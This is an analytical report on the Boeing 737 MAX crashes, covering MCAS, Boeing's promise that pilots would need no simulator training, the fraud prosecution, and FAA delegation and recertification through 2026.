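Their written report listed some faults but left out the stick shaker and the use of the switches. It also didn't mention a sensor disagreement, because the aircraft had no working alert for one. According to KNKT, only the maintenance procedure for that alert would have fixed the fault. The broken alert therefore removed one of the last chances to ground the aircraft.

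Flight 610 left Jakarta early the next morning. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel came off the runway, and the two pilots' instruments soon disagreed about speed and altitude. About two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8 (a unit is about one degree). The captain had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS off, though the cockpit recording contains no sign that the pilots knew why this helped.

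About two minutes later the flaps began to retract again. The recording contains no discussion of the change. Once the flaps were fully up, MCAS started again, and KNKT lists 26 activations in the next six and a half minutes. The captain countered the first 21 by trimming the nose back up, and mostly kept the trim between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile the first officer looked for a checklist for unreliable airspeed, read it aloud and answered air traffic control. Neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer or used the cut-out switches.

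The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The recording ended about a minute later.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS, nose down | First officer's trim, nose up | Setting after MCAS | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
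| 1 | Until the end | | | |

In that minute, MCAS trimmed down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for ten. He was pulling with more than 40 kilograms of force as the aircraft dropped at over 10,000 feet a minute.

The badly calibrated sensor and the incomplete fault report had nothing to do with Boeing's race against Airbus. But aircraft designers have to expect poor maintenance, and a single bad sensor should not have been able to put the aircraft into a dive.

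### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Boeing and the FAA directed pilots to the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer within ten days of the Lion Air crash. Boeing first named MCAS to airlines on 10 November 2018. The Ethiopian crew who took off four months later therefore had information the Lion Air pilots had lacked.

The state news agency ENA (2022) quoted Ethiopia's transport minister as saying that the left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after take-off. The captain's stick shaker started, and the autopilot, which prevents MCAS from acting, stayed on for only about half a minute. When it disconnected with the flaps up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain briefly trimmed the nose up, but a second MCAS activation moved the stabilizer down to 0.4 units.

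The pilots trimmed back to 2.3 units and then used the cut-out switches, as Boeing had advised. A third MCAS command had no effect because the trim motor had no power. But the stabilizer was still too far nose-down, the engines were still at take-off thrust and the aircraft was flying faster than permitted. At that speed, air pressing on the tail makes the trim wheel very hard to turn, and the pilots could not move it by hand.

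After more than two and a half minutes, the pilots seem to have restored power to the electric trim. They made two very short nose-up corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabilizer to 1.0 units, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's summary, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The report also includes simulator tests of the forces on the column and trim wheel. The NTSB (2023) disputed several other findings and thought the report paid too little attention to human performance. The Ethiopian bureau blamed the sensor's failure on electrical faults dating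 from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

The pilots' skill is still disputed, but the flight is strong evidence against Boeing's 2016 assumption that ordinary techniques would be enough. The crew knew the procedure and used the cut-out switches, but then could not move the stabilizer. For the procedure to work, they would have had to trim almost fully back before cutting the power, and control their speed, while distracted by several alarms.

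### The grounding and the repair

In December 2018, between the crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct it. Boeing was already working on new software, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. After the second crash, 51 other regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019, when airlines had 387 of the planes.

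The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020. By then, estimates put Boeing's direct costs at about $20 billion and its indirect losses from 1,200 cancelled orders at more than $60 billion. Those indirect losses come to about $50 million per aircraft, which is probably close to what airlines pay after discounts. The $60 billion therefore seems to measure lost revenue, and the lost profit would have been much smaller.

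Boeing announced in 2019 that the new MCAS would switch on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed. It would act only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overcome it with the control column. These changes brought MCAS much closer to the tanker's version, and Boeing made them without moving the engines or adding another sensor.

The repair confirms that Boeing could have put a safer MCAS on the same re-engined aircraft, though not necessarily quickly. The grounding lasted so long partly because reviewers found other faults in the flight computers and cockpit displays. An equally thorough review in the spring of 2016 could easily have delayed the MAX's certification.

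## The promise that pilots would need no simulator training

Boeing sold the 737 MAX on the promise that 737 NG pilots could switch to it without simulator training, although only the FAA could decide whether they needed it. Boeing employees wrote about this promise, and several gave it as a reason for decisions about the aircraft and its manuals. By contrast, nobody at Boeing seems to have written down why MCAS used one sensor.

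### What Level B meant for an airline

When a manufacturer changes an airliner, the FAA decides how much "differences training" pilots of the older model need. The training has five increasingly demanding levels, from A to E. At Level A, a pilot may only have to read a bulletin or some highlighted pages, and nobody checks what the pilot remembers. Level B covers differences that change procedures only slightly. Pilots can learn them from a lecture, a video or a computer course, and then take a test that they may mark themselves. At Level E, they must train in a full flight simulator or in the aircraft.

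Boeing aimed to limit pilot training for the MAX to 16 hours at Level B. The FAA estimated that pilots could finish the course it eventually approved in about two hours, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Simulator training would have been much harder to arrange. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. American Airlines had one for its 4,200 pilots who flew the 737, and Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots.

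By a rough calculation, American might have needed 350 days to train its pilots on one simulator. This assumes that pilots train in pairs, that each session lasts three hours, and that the simulator runs 18 hours a day, every day of the year. The simulator could then handle six sessions, or 12 pilots, a day.

| Airline | Pilots | MAX simulators | Two pilots per session | One pilot per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
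| American | 4,200 | 1 | 11.5 months | 23 months |
| Southwest | 10,000 | 3 | 9 months | 18 months |

The House committee's staff thought putting pilots through simulator training could take years, which is plausible if pilots train one at a time or if the simulators are also needed for routine training.

But American didn't need to train all its 737 pilots before flying the MAX. It had 24 MAXs at the end of 2019. If each needed 12 pilots, the airline could have trained all 288 in 24 days. The simulator shortage mainly threatened its ability to assign any 737 pilot to any 737, which it would not have had until the rest were trained.

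Boeing had also helped create the simulator shortage, because airlines that expected to need MAX simulators would presumably have ordered more. By February 2015 Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot responsible for agreeing training requirements with the FAA, was warning that anything above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators. Withdrawing the promise would have cost Boeing more the longer airlines relied on it.

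### The Southwest clause

In December 2011, four months after launching the MAX, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest, the plane's first American customer. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator sessions or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also cover Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first ten hours.

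Southwest planned to have nearly 400 MAXs by 2026, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Southwest had only an option to buy 115 of those aircraft, and without them the cost would have been about $280 million.

The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million payment would have taken 7 or 8 per cent of that profit. At the peak production rate of 52 aircraft a month, Boeing would have earned the $400 million in less than three weeks. The direct costs of the crashes alone were later about 50 times that amount.

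The Southwest clause was therefore too small to explain much by itself, but Boeing's total exposure may have been far greater. If every customer had the same terms, Boeing would have owed $5 billion for the 5,000 or so MAXs on order in 2018, probably more than the aircraft cost to develop. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the House committee's staff that losing Level B would have delayed the aircraft's entry into service, and that compensating airlines would have been the "larger impact".

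Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, both said they had no part in the Southwest negotiations and knew little about the contract. The difference between two training limits gives their account some support. Teal's limit was 16 hours, but Southwest could claim its costs after ten, so his engineers could have met their target and still left Boeing owing Southwest money. The engineers seem to have been working towards a general goal rather than trying to avoid the penalty in the Southwest contract.

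### A promise made before the review

Boeing signed the Southwest contract more than five years before the FAA certified the MAX. In September 2013 Forkner listed training "no greater than level B" among the programme's "Ground Rules". In a March 2014 slide presentation, Boeing promised Ethiopian Airlines training "limited to Level B Training only", with a small note that this depended on certification.

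By then the promise was discouraging changes to the aircraft. That same month, an employee worried about some new cockpit alerts because "we told all our customers" that the MAX would need no more than Level B training. Losing Level B, the employee wrote, would have "very severe consequences".

On 11 July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release, without the caveat, that pilots certified on the NG "will not require a simulator course to transition to the 737 MAX". The FAA had not agreed to this and would not rule on it for another two years. In April 2015 someone at Boeing's supplier Rockwell Collins wrote to ask the agency whether Boeing had any agreement to support the claim.

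In May 2015, the FAA's evaluators in Seattle, who decided on pilot training for the MAX, disagreed with Boeing. One of them wrote that computer-based training would probably be insufficient and listed six new systems, not including MCAS, that might require more. Three seemed likely to need a simulator, including a warning system for steep banking. The evaluators also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the newest certification rules because of the effect on pilot training. Boeing had also been worried about training when it sought its exemption from the modern alerting display.

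Forkner was under considerable pressure. In December 2014 he told a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". Two months later he asked Leverkuhn and Teal to intervene with the evaluators, who refused to give even a preliminary answer until they had finished their flight tests. In November 2015 he wrote that failing to get Level B for the bank-warning system would be "a planet-killer for the MAX".

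The evaluators tested the aircraft in 2016 and provisionally approved Level B on 17 August, believing that Boeing had dealt with their concerns. Forkner had already emailed the news to 40 colleagues, with five exclamation marks in the subject line. In September, Boeing gave his team an award, partly for its work on the training.

Boeing's aim was not unusual. The FAA's evaluators noted that manufacturers commonly ask for as little training as possible to save their customers money. The evaluators made Boeing wait and flew the aircraft before deciding. But they were concentrating on other systems, and they learned only after the Lion Air crash that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016. If they had known, they might have decided differently.

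### The airspeed system Boeing left out

An airliner normally works out its airspeed from the pressure of the air entering small tubes on its nose. If a tube is blocked or another part of the system fails, the pilots may see a false speed or none at all. A synthetic airspeed system calculates a backup estimate from the aircraft's GPS ground speed, the last known wind, the direction the aircraft is pointing and its angle of attack. Boeing already used such a system on the 787.

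In February 2013 one of Boeing's 737 technical pilots warned against making it standard on the MAX. The pilot said it would greatly change the emergency checklist for unreliable airspeed, part of which pilots have to memorise, and that this would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

In March 2014, other Boeing employees, who were studying how to prevent loss-of-control accidents, recommended adding synthetic airspeed to both the NG and the MAX at the next suitable software update. They noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model on which pilots could not replace bad air data on a display with good data. A false airspeed could also set off a stick shaker that the pilots could not stop.

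Boeing did not add the system. An engineer later said in an internal complaint that managers had rejected it three times because of its cost and its possible effect on training, and that Teal had made the final decision. The Seattle Times reported the complaint after the crashes. Leverkuhn told the House committee's staff that he had not heard of the proposal until the press reported it.

The 2013 email is unusually direct evidence that the training promise counted against a safety feature, and it was written well before anyone had a crash to explain. It doesn't show that training alone decided the matter, since Boeing could not simply copy the 787's system and the engineer's complaint also mentioned cost. Nor did the promise block every new safety feature. Boeing kept the bank-warning system even though Forkner feared it would mean losing Level B.

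Synthetic airspeed might have helped the Lion Air crew. Their speed displays disagreed, and the first officer spent much of the flight looking for the checklist for that problem. Because the system uses the angle of attack to estimate airspeed, losing the estimate could also have hinted that an angle-of-attack sensor was faulty. The House committee suggests only that the system might have given the pilots another clue. MCAS would still have pushed the nose down, without the pilots knowing that it existed.

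### Keeping MCAS out of the manuals

At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as part of the older Speed Trim system. They were worried about the cost of new manuals. They also feared that drawing attention to MCAS as something new could lead to "greater certification and training impact", according to an email summarising the discussion. A Boeing employee who did approval work on the FAA's behalf accepted the plan.

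Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned it by name to regulators and customers and described it as new. This is partly true. In July 2014, Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation with two slides on MCAS. The system was also technically part of Speed Trim, so Boeing's description was not false.

The description still made MCAS easier to overlook. During certification, the FAA prepared 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required an issue paper on it, which would probably have revealed the danger of the stabilizer overpowering the elevator.

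The events of 30 March 2016 are harder to judge. At about 8 a.m., Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS. At 11:16, Forkner emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only "WAY outside" normal flight.

This was a reasonable description of the original MCAS, which needed both a high angle of attack and a high G-force to activate, but it was wrong about the version Boeing had approved that morning. The FAA official didn't know about the change and agreed to the request.

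The House committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner knew either, and could not interview him. Leverkuhn and Teal thought someone should have told him but weren't certain anyone had. The timing looks suspicious, but it could also be explained by too little communication between the people designing MCAS and the people writing its manuals. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the NG and the MAX as well.

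Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, rather than every detail of its systems. That principle is sensible because important instructions are easy to miss in a very long manual, but employees had recorded a different reason in 2013.

The promise also depended on pilots being able to handle a fault without knowing its cause. Indonesian investigators pointed out that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing was still defending to the FAA its omission of MCAS from the manuals. By October, its chief engineer for airliners accepted that pilots wanted more information and promised to add it.

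### Airlines that asked about simulators

Airlines and foreign regulators could still require simulator sessions after the FAA's ruling. In March 2017, the month the MAX was certified, Forkner told a colleague in sales that there must be no such requirement and that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". He was prepared to go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to impose one.

In June Forkner persuaded one airline not to require simulator training. He told the airline that a requirement would be "quite burdensome". He also said Boeing did not understand what pilots would gain from a three-hour session, since there was only one procedural difference once the engines were running, the lack of an "off" position on the landing-gear handle. The airline's name is redacted in the published emails, but the same week he told a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator "because of their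 own stupidity". In December he boasted of making another foreign airline feel stupid for wanting extra training and of saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

Boeing apologised for these and other messages in January 2020. Leverkuhn and Teal said they had not known about the messages, and Forkner did not report to either man. Forkner's manner may have been his own, but Boeing also wanted to avoid simulator training and had given his team an award for pursuing that goal.

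Simulator sessions in 2017 might not have done much to prepare pilots for what happened in the crashes, because instructors could hardly have taught them to deal with a system that Boeing had left out of its training material. The simulators also had problems, and in February 2018 an employee counted 180 discrepancy reports for the one near London's Gatwick airport. Boeing said in 2020 that these were early difficulties and that all its MAX simulators now worked properly.

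Simulator practice with a false stall warning and conflicting speed displays could still have helped, because both crews faced those problems before MCAS activated. But leaving MCAS out of the manuals probably did more harm than talking airlines out of simulator training, because it weakened every kind of training they might have chosen.

### Boeing's case for similar aircraft

Teal told the House committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective", but that the FAA "was the one that would determine" the training. He said he had expected to achieve Level B by following Boeing's design process, and that needing more "was never really a concern". But his own email of May 2013 listed pilot training among the programme's open risks and linked that risk to MCAS. He also received Forkner's request for help in 2015. Teal may have been confident by the end, but people around him had been worried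 about the training requirement for years.

He and Leverkuhn also argued that making the two aircraft similar was a safety measure. Leverkuhn gave the example of a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two handle alike, the pilot does not have to keep track of which one they are flying. Leverkuhn said Boeing had given up on including the older 737 Classic in the same arrangement because it was too different, which suggests the company recognised some limit.

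Similar handling probably does prevent mistakes, particularly in an emergency, when pilots fall back on habit, but that doesn't justify withholding training where the aircraft differ. Three hours of simulator training on MCAS would not have made the two aircraft handle any less alike. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots should have been able to experience MCAS and its failures in simulation, because it was new automation that directly affected control of the aircraft.

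Teal also said that a regulator's demand for more training would have been a sign that Boeing had not produced the "safe airplane" its requirements called for. This attitude may have done as much damage as the money, because it meant that asking for a simulator session was criticizing the design.

On 7 January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service. The New York Times reported that pilots in recent simulator tests had not used the right procedures in emergencies. The FAA required the training when it lifted the grounding that November.

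Boeing would have wanted to keep training short even if Airbus had never launched the A320neo, but the neo gave airlines an alternative to Boeing. Boeing offered Southwest the clause only five months after American had ordered jets from Airbus.

Catch-up pressure therefore probably explains why Boeing made such a firm promise so early. It doesn't explain as well what Forkner told airlines in 2017, when the MAX was already certified and had thousands of orders. By then Boeing was protecting the money that it and its customers would save by avoiding simulator training.

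### The fraud case

The US Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The total included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, which was Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding full-flight simulator training.

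The case centred on what Forkner did after 15 November 2016, when he saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", which suggests that nobody had told him about the March redesign. Prosecutors alleged that he then failed to correct what he had told the FAA's evaluators and asked them to remove MCAS from the table of differences. The evaluators had provisionally approved Level B three months before his discovery, so the alleged deception helped Boeing keep that approval but can't explain how Boeing got it.

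A jury in Texas acquitted Forkner in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. The four remaining counts accused him of defrauding Boeing's airline customers, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Boeing had deceived the FAA. Still, the verdict is somewhat at odds with the company's admission, which rested largely on his conduct. Prosecutors charged no other individual.

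The victims' families had not known that prosecutors were negotiating with Boeing. In February 2020 the Justice Department had told one of their representatives that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, according to the Fifth Circuit's appeal ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The department later apologised for failing to consult the families and blamed an internal miscommunication. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, held that the people killed were legally victims of Boeing's crime. He reasoned that without the deception the FAA would have required more training, and the pilots in Indonesia and Ethiopia would have received it.

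This was a judicial finding that inadequate training caused deaths, but O'Connor made it in a ruling on victims' rights, without a trial. He also assumed that the extra training would have covered the failure behind the crashes. *United States v. Boeing Company*, the Department of Justice's official page on the case, records that Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, despite its earlier admission. The following month O'Connor ruled that the department had violated the families' right to confer, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

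On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement. In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement, on the narrower ground that it had failed to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud.

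In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor for three years. O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to a provision on diversity in choosing the monitor and to the limited role the deal gave the court.

In May 2025 the department changed course and signed an agreement not to prosecute Boeing. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a criminal case against Boeing*. This argument was reasonable after Forkner's acquittal, but it is less persuasive for a company that had already admitted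 the conduct and agreed to plead guilty.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he found the families' objections compelling but thought earlier cases prevented him from blocking the dismissal. Thirty-one families asked the appeals court to revive the prosecution. Boeing's lawyer replied that more than 60 families had supported the settlement.

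The Fifth Circuit ruled against the families on 31 March 2026. It held that their objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. It also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to consider whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The Justice Department can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, but no jury has considered whether the company defrauded the FAA.

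## Schedule, delegated review and other explanations of the MAX failure

Even if Boeing had told the FAA everything about MCAS, a rule would still have limited what the agency examined on the MAX, and Boeing's own employees would have done most of the review. Official reviewers disagreed about how much the rule and the delegation mattered. Other critics have blamed Boeing's merger with another manufacturer, the pilots, or ordinary mistakes that look obvious only in retrospect. To the extent that these explanations are right, the race with Airbus explains less of the failure.

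### A changed 737 with 201 differences

The original 737 certificate dates from 1967, and Boeing had already added eleven derivatives to it when it applied for the MAX in January 2012. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing listed 201 changes: 94 to systems, 56 to the airframe, 36 to the engines and 15 to payload equipment. Boeing did not need a new certificate just because there were so many changes, since the rule depends on how extensive the change is as a whole. The FAA found the change significant in 2012, but by December 2019, with the aircraft grounded, its website described the same differences as "minor changes".

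The changed-product rule suits a new door or a stronger wheel, which engineers can assess more or less separately, but it suited MCAS badly. A false angle-of-attack reading could set off MCAS, the stick shaker and warnings about speed and altitude at once, and most of those warnings belonged to older systems that already had approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that examined the MAX's flight controls, found that the rule did not require anyone to analyse all such interactions across the whole aircraft. It also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements, so a manufacturer could keep amending a 1967 design indefinitely.

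The exception for crew alerting shows how the rule worked in practice. The current standard required the system to alert pilots through at least two senses and to hold back inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing proposed arguing that the cost of complying was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and said the programme would need help from its finance staff on "how to structure our cost story". The presentation also listed "buy-in" from the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

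The rule allows an exception where compliance is impractical, so Boeing was entitled to argue about cost, but recruiting the FAA's representatives to support that argument is harder to defend. In February 2014 the FAA recorded that a major reason for Boeing's request was to keep the flight deck like those of earlier 737s. The agency granted the request, so the 737 remained the only airliner Boeing sold without a modern alerting system.

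Such a system would not have told pilots that MCAS existed. But the NTSB concluded in 2019 that several simultaneous alerts make it harder for pilots to choose the right procedure, and both crews had faced that problem.

### The alerting exemption in 2026

In December 2020 Congress required new airliners to have a modern alerting system, but gave Boeing two years to finish certifying the MAX versions already under review. The smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, missed that deadline, and in December 2022 Congress changed the terms. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that the full alerting requirement now covers only designs for which the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020. The MAX must have two narrower improvements:

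- A synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system, which guards against false readings from the physical sensors.
- A way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

Both address what happened in the crashes, when a single bad sensor kept the stick shaker running and the pilots had no simple way to silence it.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, more than eight years after its first flight, compared with about 13 months for the first MAX model. According to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), the delay reflected technical problems and closer scrutiny after the crashes. Before approving the aircraft, the FAA (2026) required updated flight-control software, better crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet. The agency also carried out or directly reviewed significant work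 on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (how people interact with equipment).

The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 reform law. That is true only of the law as Congress later amended it, because the MAX 10 is still exempt from the alerting requirement for newer designs.

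Its approval also started two deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027 the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX without both improvements, and from October 2029 airlines may not fly any MAX that lacks them. Airlines had received about 2,500 MAXs when the MAX 10 was approved, so most of the work will be on aircraft already in service.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

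The FAA has delegated some of its work to people in the industry for more than fifty years. It does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and a manufacturer's specialists often know a system better than any outsider could. Regulators in other countries also delegate work in this way.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who might work for a manufacturer or independently, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which took full effect in 2009. Boeing could now appoint its own "authorised representatives", who made findings on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and supervised them. A former Boeing safety engineer who worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA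 would.

Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, including 23 or 24 engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer. Only six of the engineers were senior. The international panel counted two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new engineers with limited experience.

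At first, in 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent.

The final share was not unusual, despite the increase. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Which tasks the FAA delegated matters more than the share. It was supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety and delegate well-understood, low-risk work. The international panel found that the FAA first kept safety documents related to MCAS and later delegated them to Boeing.

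The 2005 system also reduced contact between the representatives and the FAA. Boeing managers and advisers relayed information between the two, partly to spare the agency's specialists from too many enquiries. Representatives had no specific duty to report concerns outside a formal requirement. Several knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, the repeated activations or the broken sensor alert, and the House committee found that they did not tell the FAA.

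### Three FAA offices and one system

Responsibility for MCAS was also split among offices within the FAA. When Boeing made the system more powerful in March 2016, three of these offices arguably should have been told.

| FAA office | Its role on the MAX | What it knew about the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training requirements | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |
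| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversight of Boeing's certification work | Its responsible staff learned of it after the Lion Air crash |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Flight tests of the aircraft's handling | Knew, because the redesign affected its tests |

The test pilots did not pass the information to the other offices, and no central authority at the FAA was in charge of the whole certification.

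In February 2016 an authorised representative complained that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed testing plans and others gave almost none. The representative had "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting" and called the situation a "crisis in confidence".

### Undue pressure at Boeing and the FAA

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about "undue pressure", meaning attempts to influence the decisions they made for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, who ran the MAX programme, knew of the survey but told the House committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

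In its summary, the committee says the 39 per cent had "experienced" undue pressure, a stronger claim than in its detailed account. The representatives worked across Boeing, so the figures cannot show how many felt pressure over MCAS or because of competition from Airbus. Still, the system depended on these employees to speak up, so fear of reporting was a serious weakness.

The FAA had a related problem. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in its certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But across the wider safety organisation, 69 per cent of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns. Only a quarter of staff replied, and the survey ended nearly a year after the second crash, so the unhappiest employees may have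 been more likely to take part.

### Three reviews and a new law

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, the harshest of the main official reviews. They concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that the agency's certification of the MAX was "grossly insufficient". The staff had access to far more of Boeing's emails than the other reviewers had, but they were also arguing for legislation.

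The international panel, which included the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, reported to the FAA in October 2019. Its report was more technical than the House staff's and dealt less with motive, but the panel agreed with much of the staff's criticism of delegation. It recommended more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas and a review of whether Boeing's representatives were free from undue pressure. This agreement matters because the panel's members had no stake in American party politics, although some of their agencies had also approved the MAX.

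The Transportation Department's special committee, which reported in January 2020, was milder. It regarded delegation as an established and effective part of certification, and wanted to improve it rather than cut it back. It also reportedly concluded, on the changed-product rule, that a new certificate would not have made the MAX safer, which suited both Boeing and the FAA. But it conceded much of the international panel's criticism by accepting that reviewers should consider how changes affect the rest of an aircraft and how several changes together affect the crew.

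Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made several changes that correspond closely to failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including how a system that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command may fail.
- The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before delegating the review of a critical design feature.
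- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and their companies may not interfere with that work.
- Large manufacturers must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks.
- Employees of manufacturers have legal protection if they report safety violations.

The disclosure rule would almost certainly have covered MCAS. It would not have corrected an engineer's honest mistake about how pilots would react, although the check on assumptions might have. The law also required the FAA to reform the changed-product rule, but in July 2026 the agency's advisers were still asking it to define the phrases that the rule's exceptions depend on.

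The law kept delegation, and the FAA has since returned some work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had removed for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Before the announcement, Boeing and the FAA had issued certificates for some aircraft on alternate weeks, and eight months of data showed comparable quality findings whichever of them did the work.

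An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft is safe to operate. It comes long after engineers have approved the design, so the July decision concerns manufacturing quality. An inspector could have checked every part of the Lion Air jet when it left the factory and found MCAS exactly as Boeing designed it.

### The countdown clock and other signs of haste

The best-known sign of schedule pressure on the MAX is a countdown clock that kept the programme's deadlines in view of staff. The clock is weak evidence by itself, because many large projects have something similar and it does not show that anyone skipped a test to meet a date.

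The New York Times investigation by Gelles and colleagues has better evidence from the early years. Former employees told its reporters that engineers had to submit technical drawings at roughly twice the normal pace. One would expect such pressure after Boeing committed to the MAX so suddenly in 2011. The 2012 presentation on crew alerting is even better evidence, because Boeing wrote it at the time and named "schedule risk" as a reason to avoid the modern system.

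In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, urged the plant's head to stop production because staff were exhausted and were completing jobs out of sequence. Boeing did not stop the line. Pierson's warning came before either crash, so hindsight did not shape it. But the fault in MCAS was in its design, and the faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane was a replacement part. The factory's problems would be relevant to the crashes mainly if the Ethiopian investigators, rather than the NTSB, were right about why the sensor failed on flight 302.

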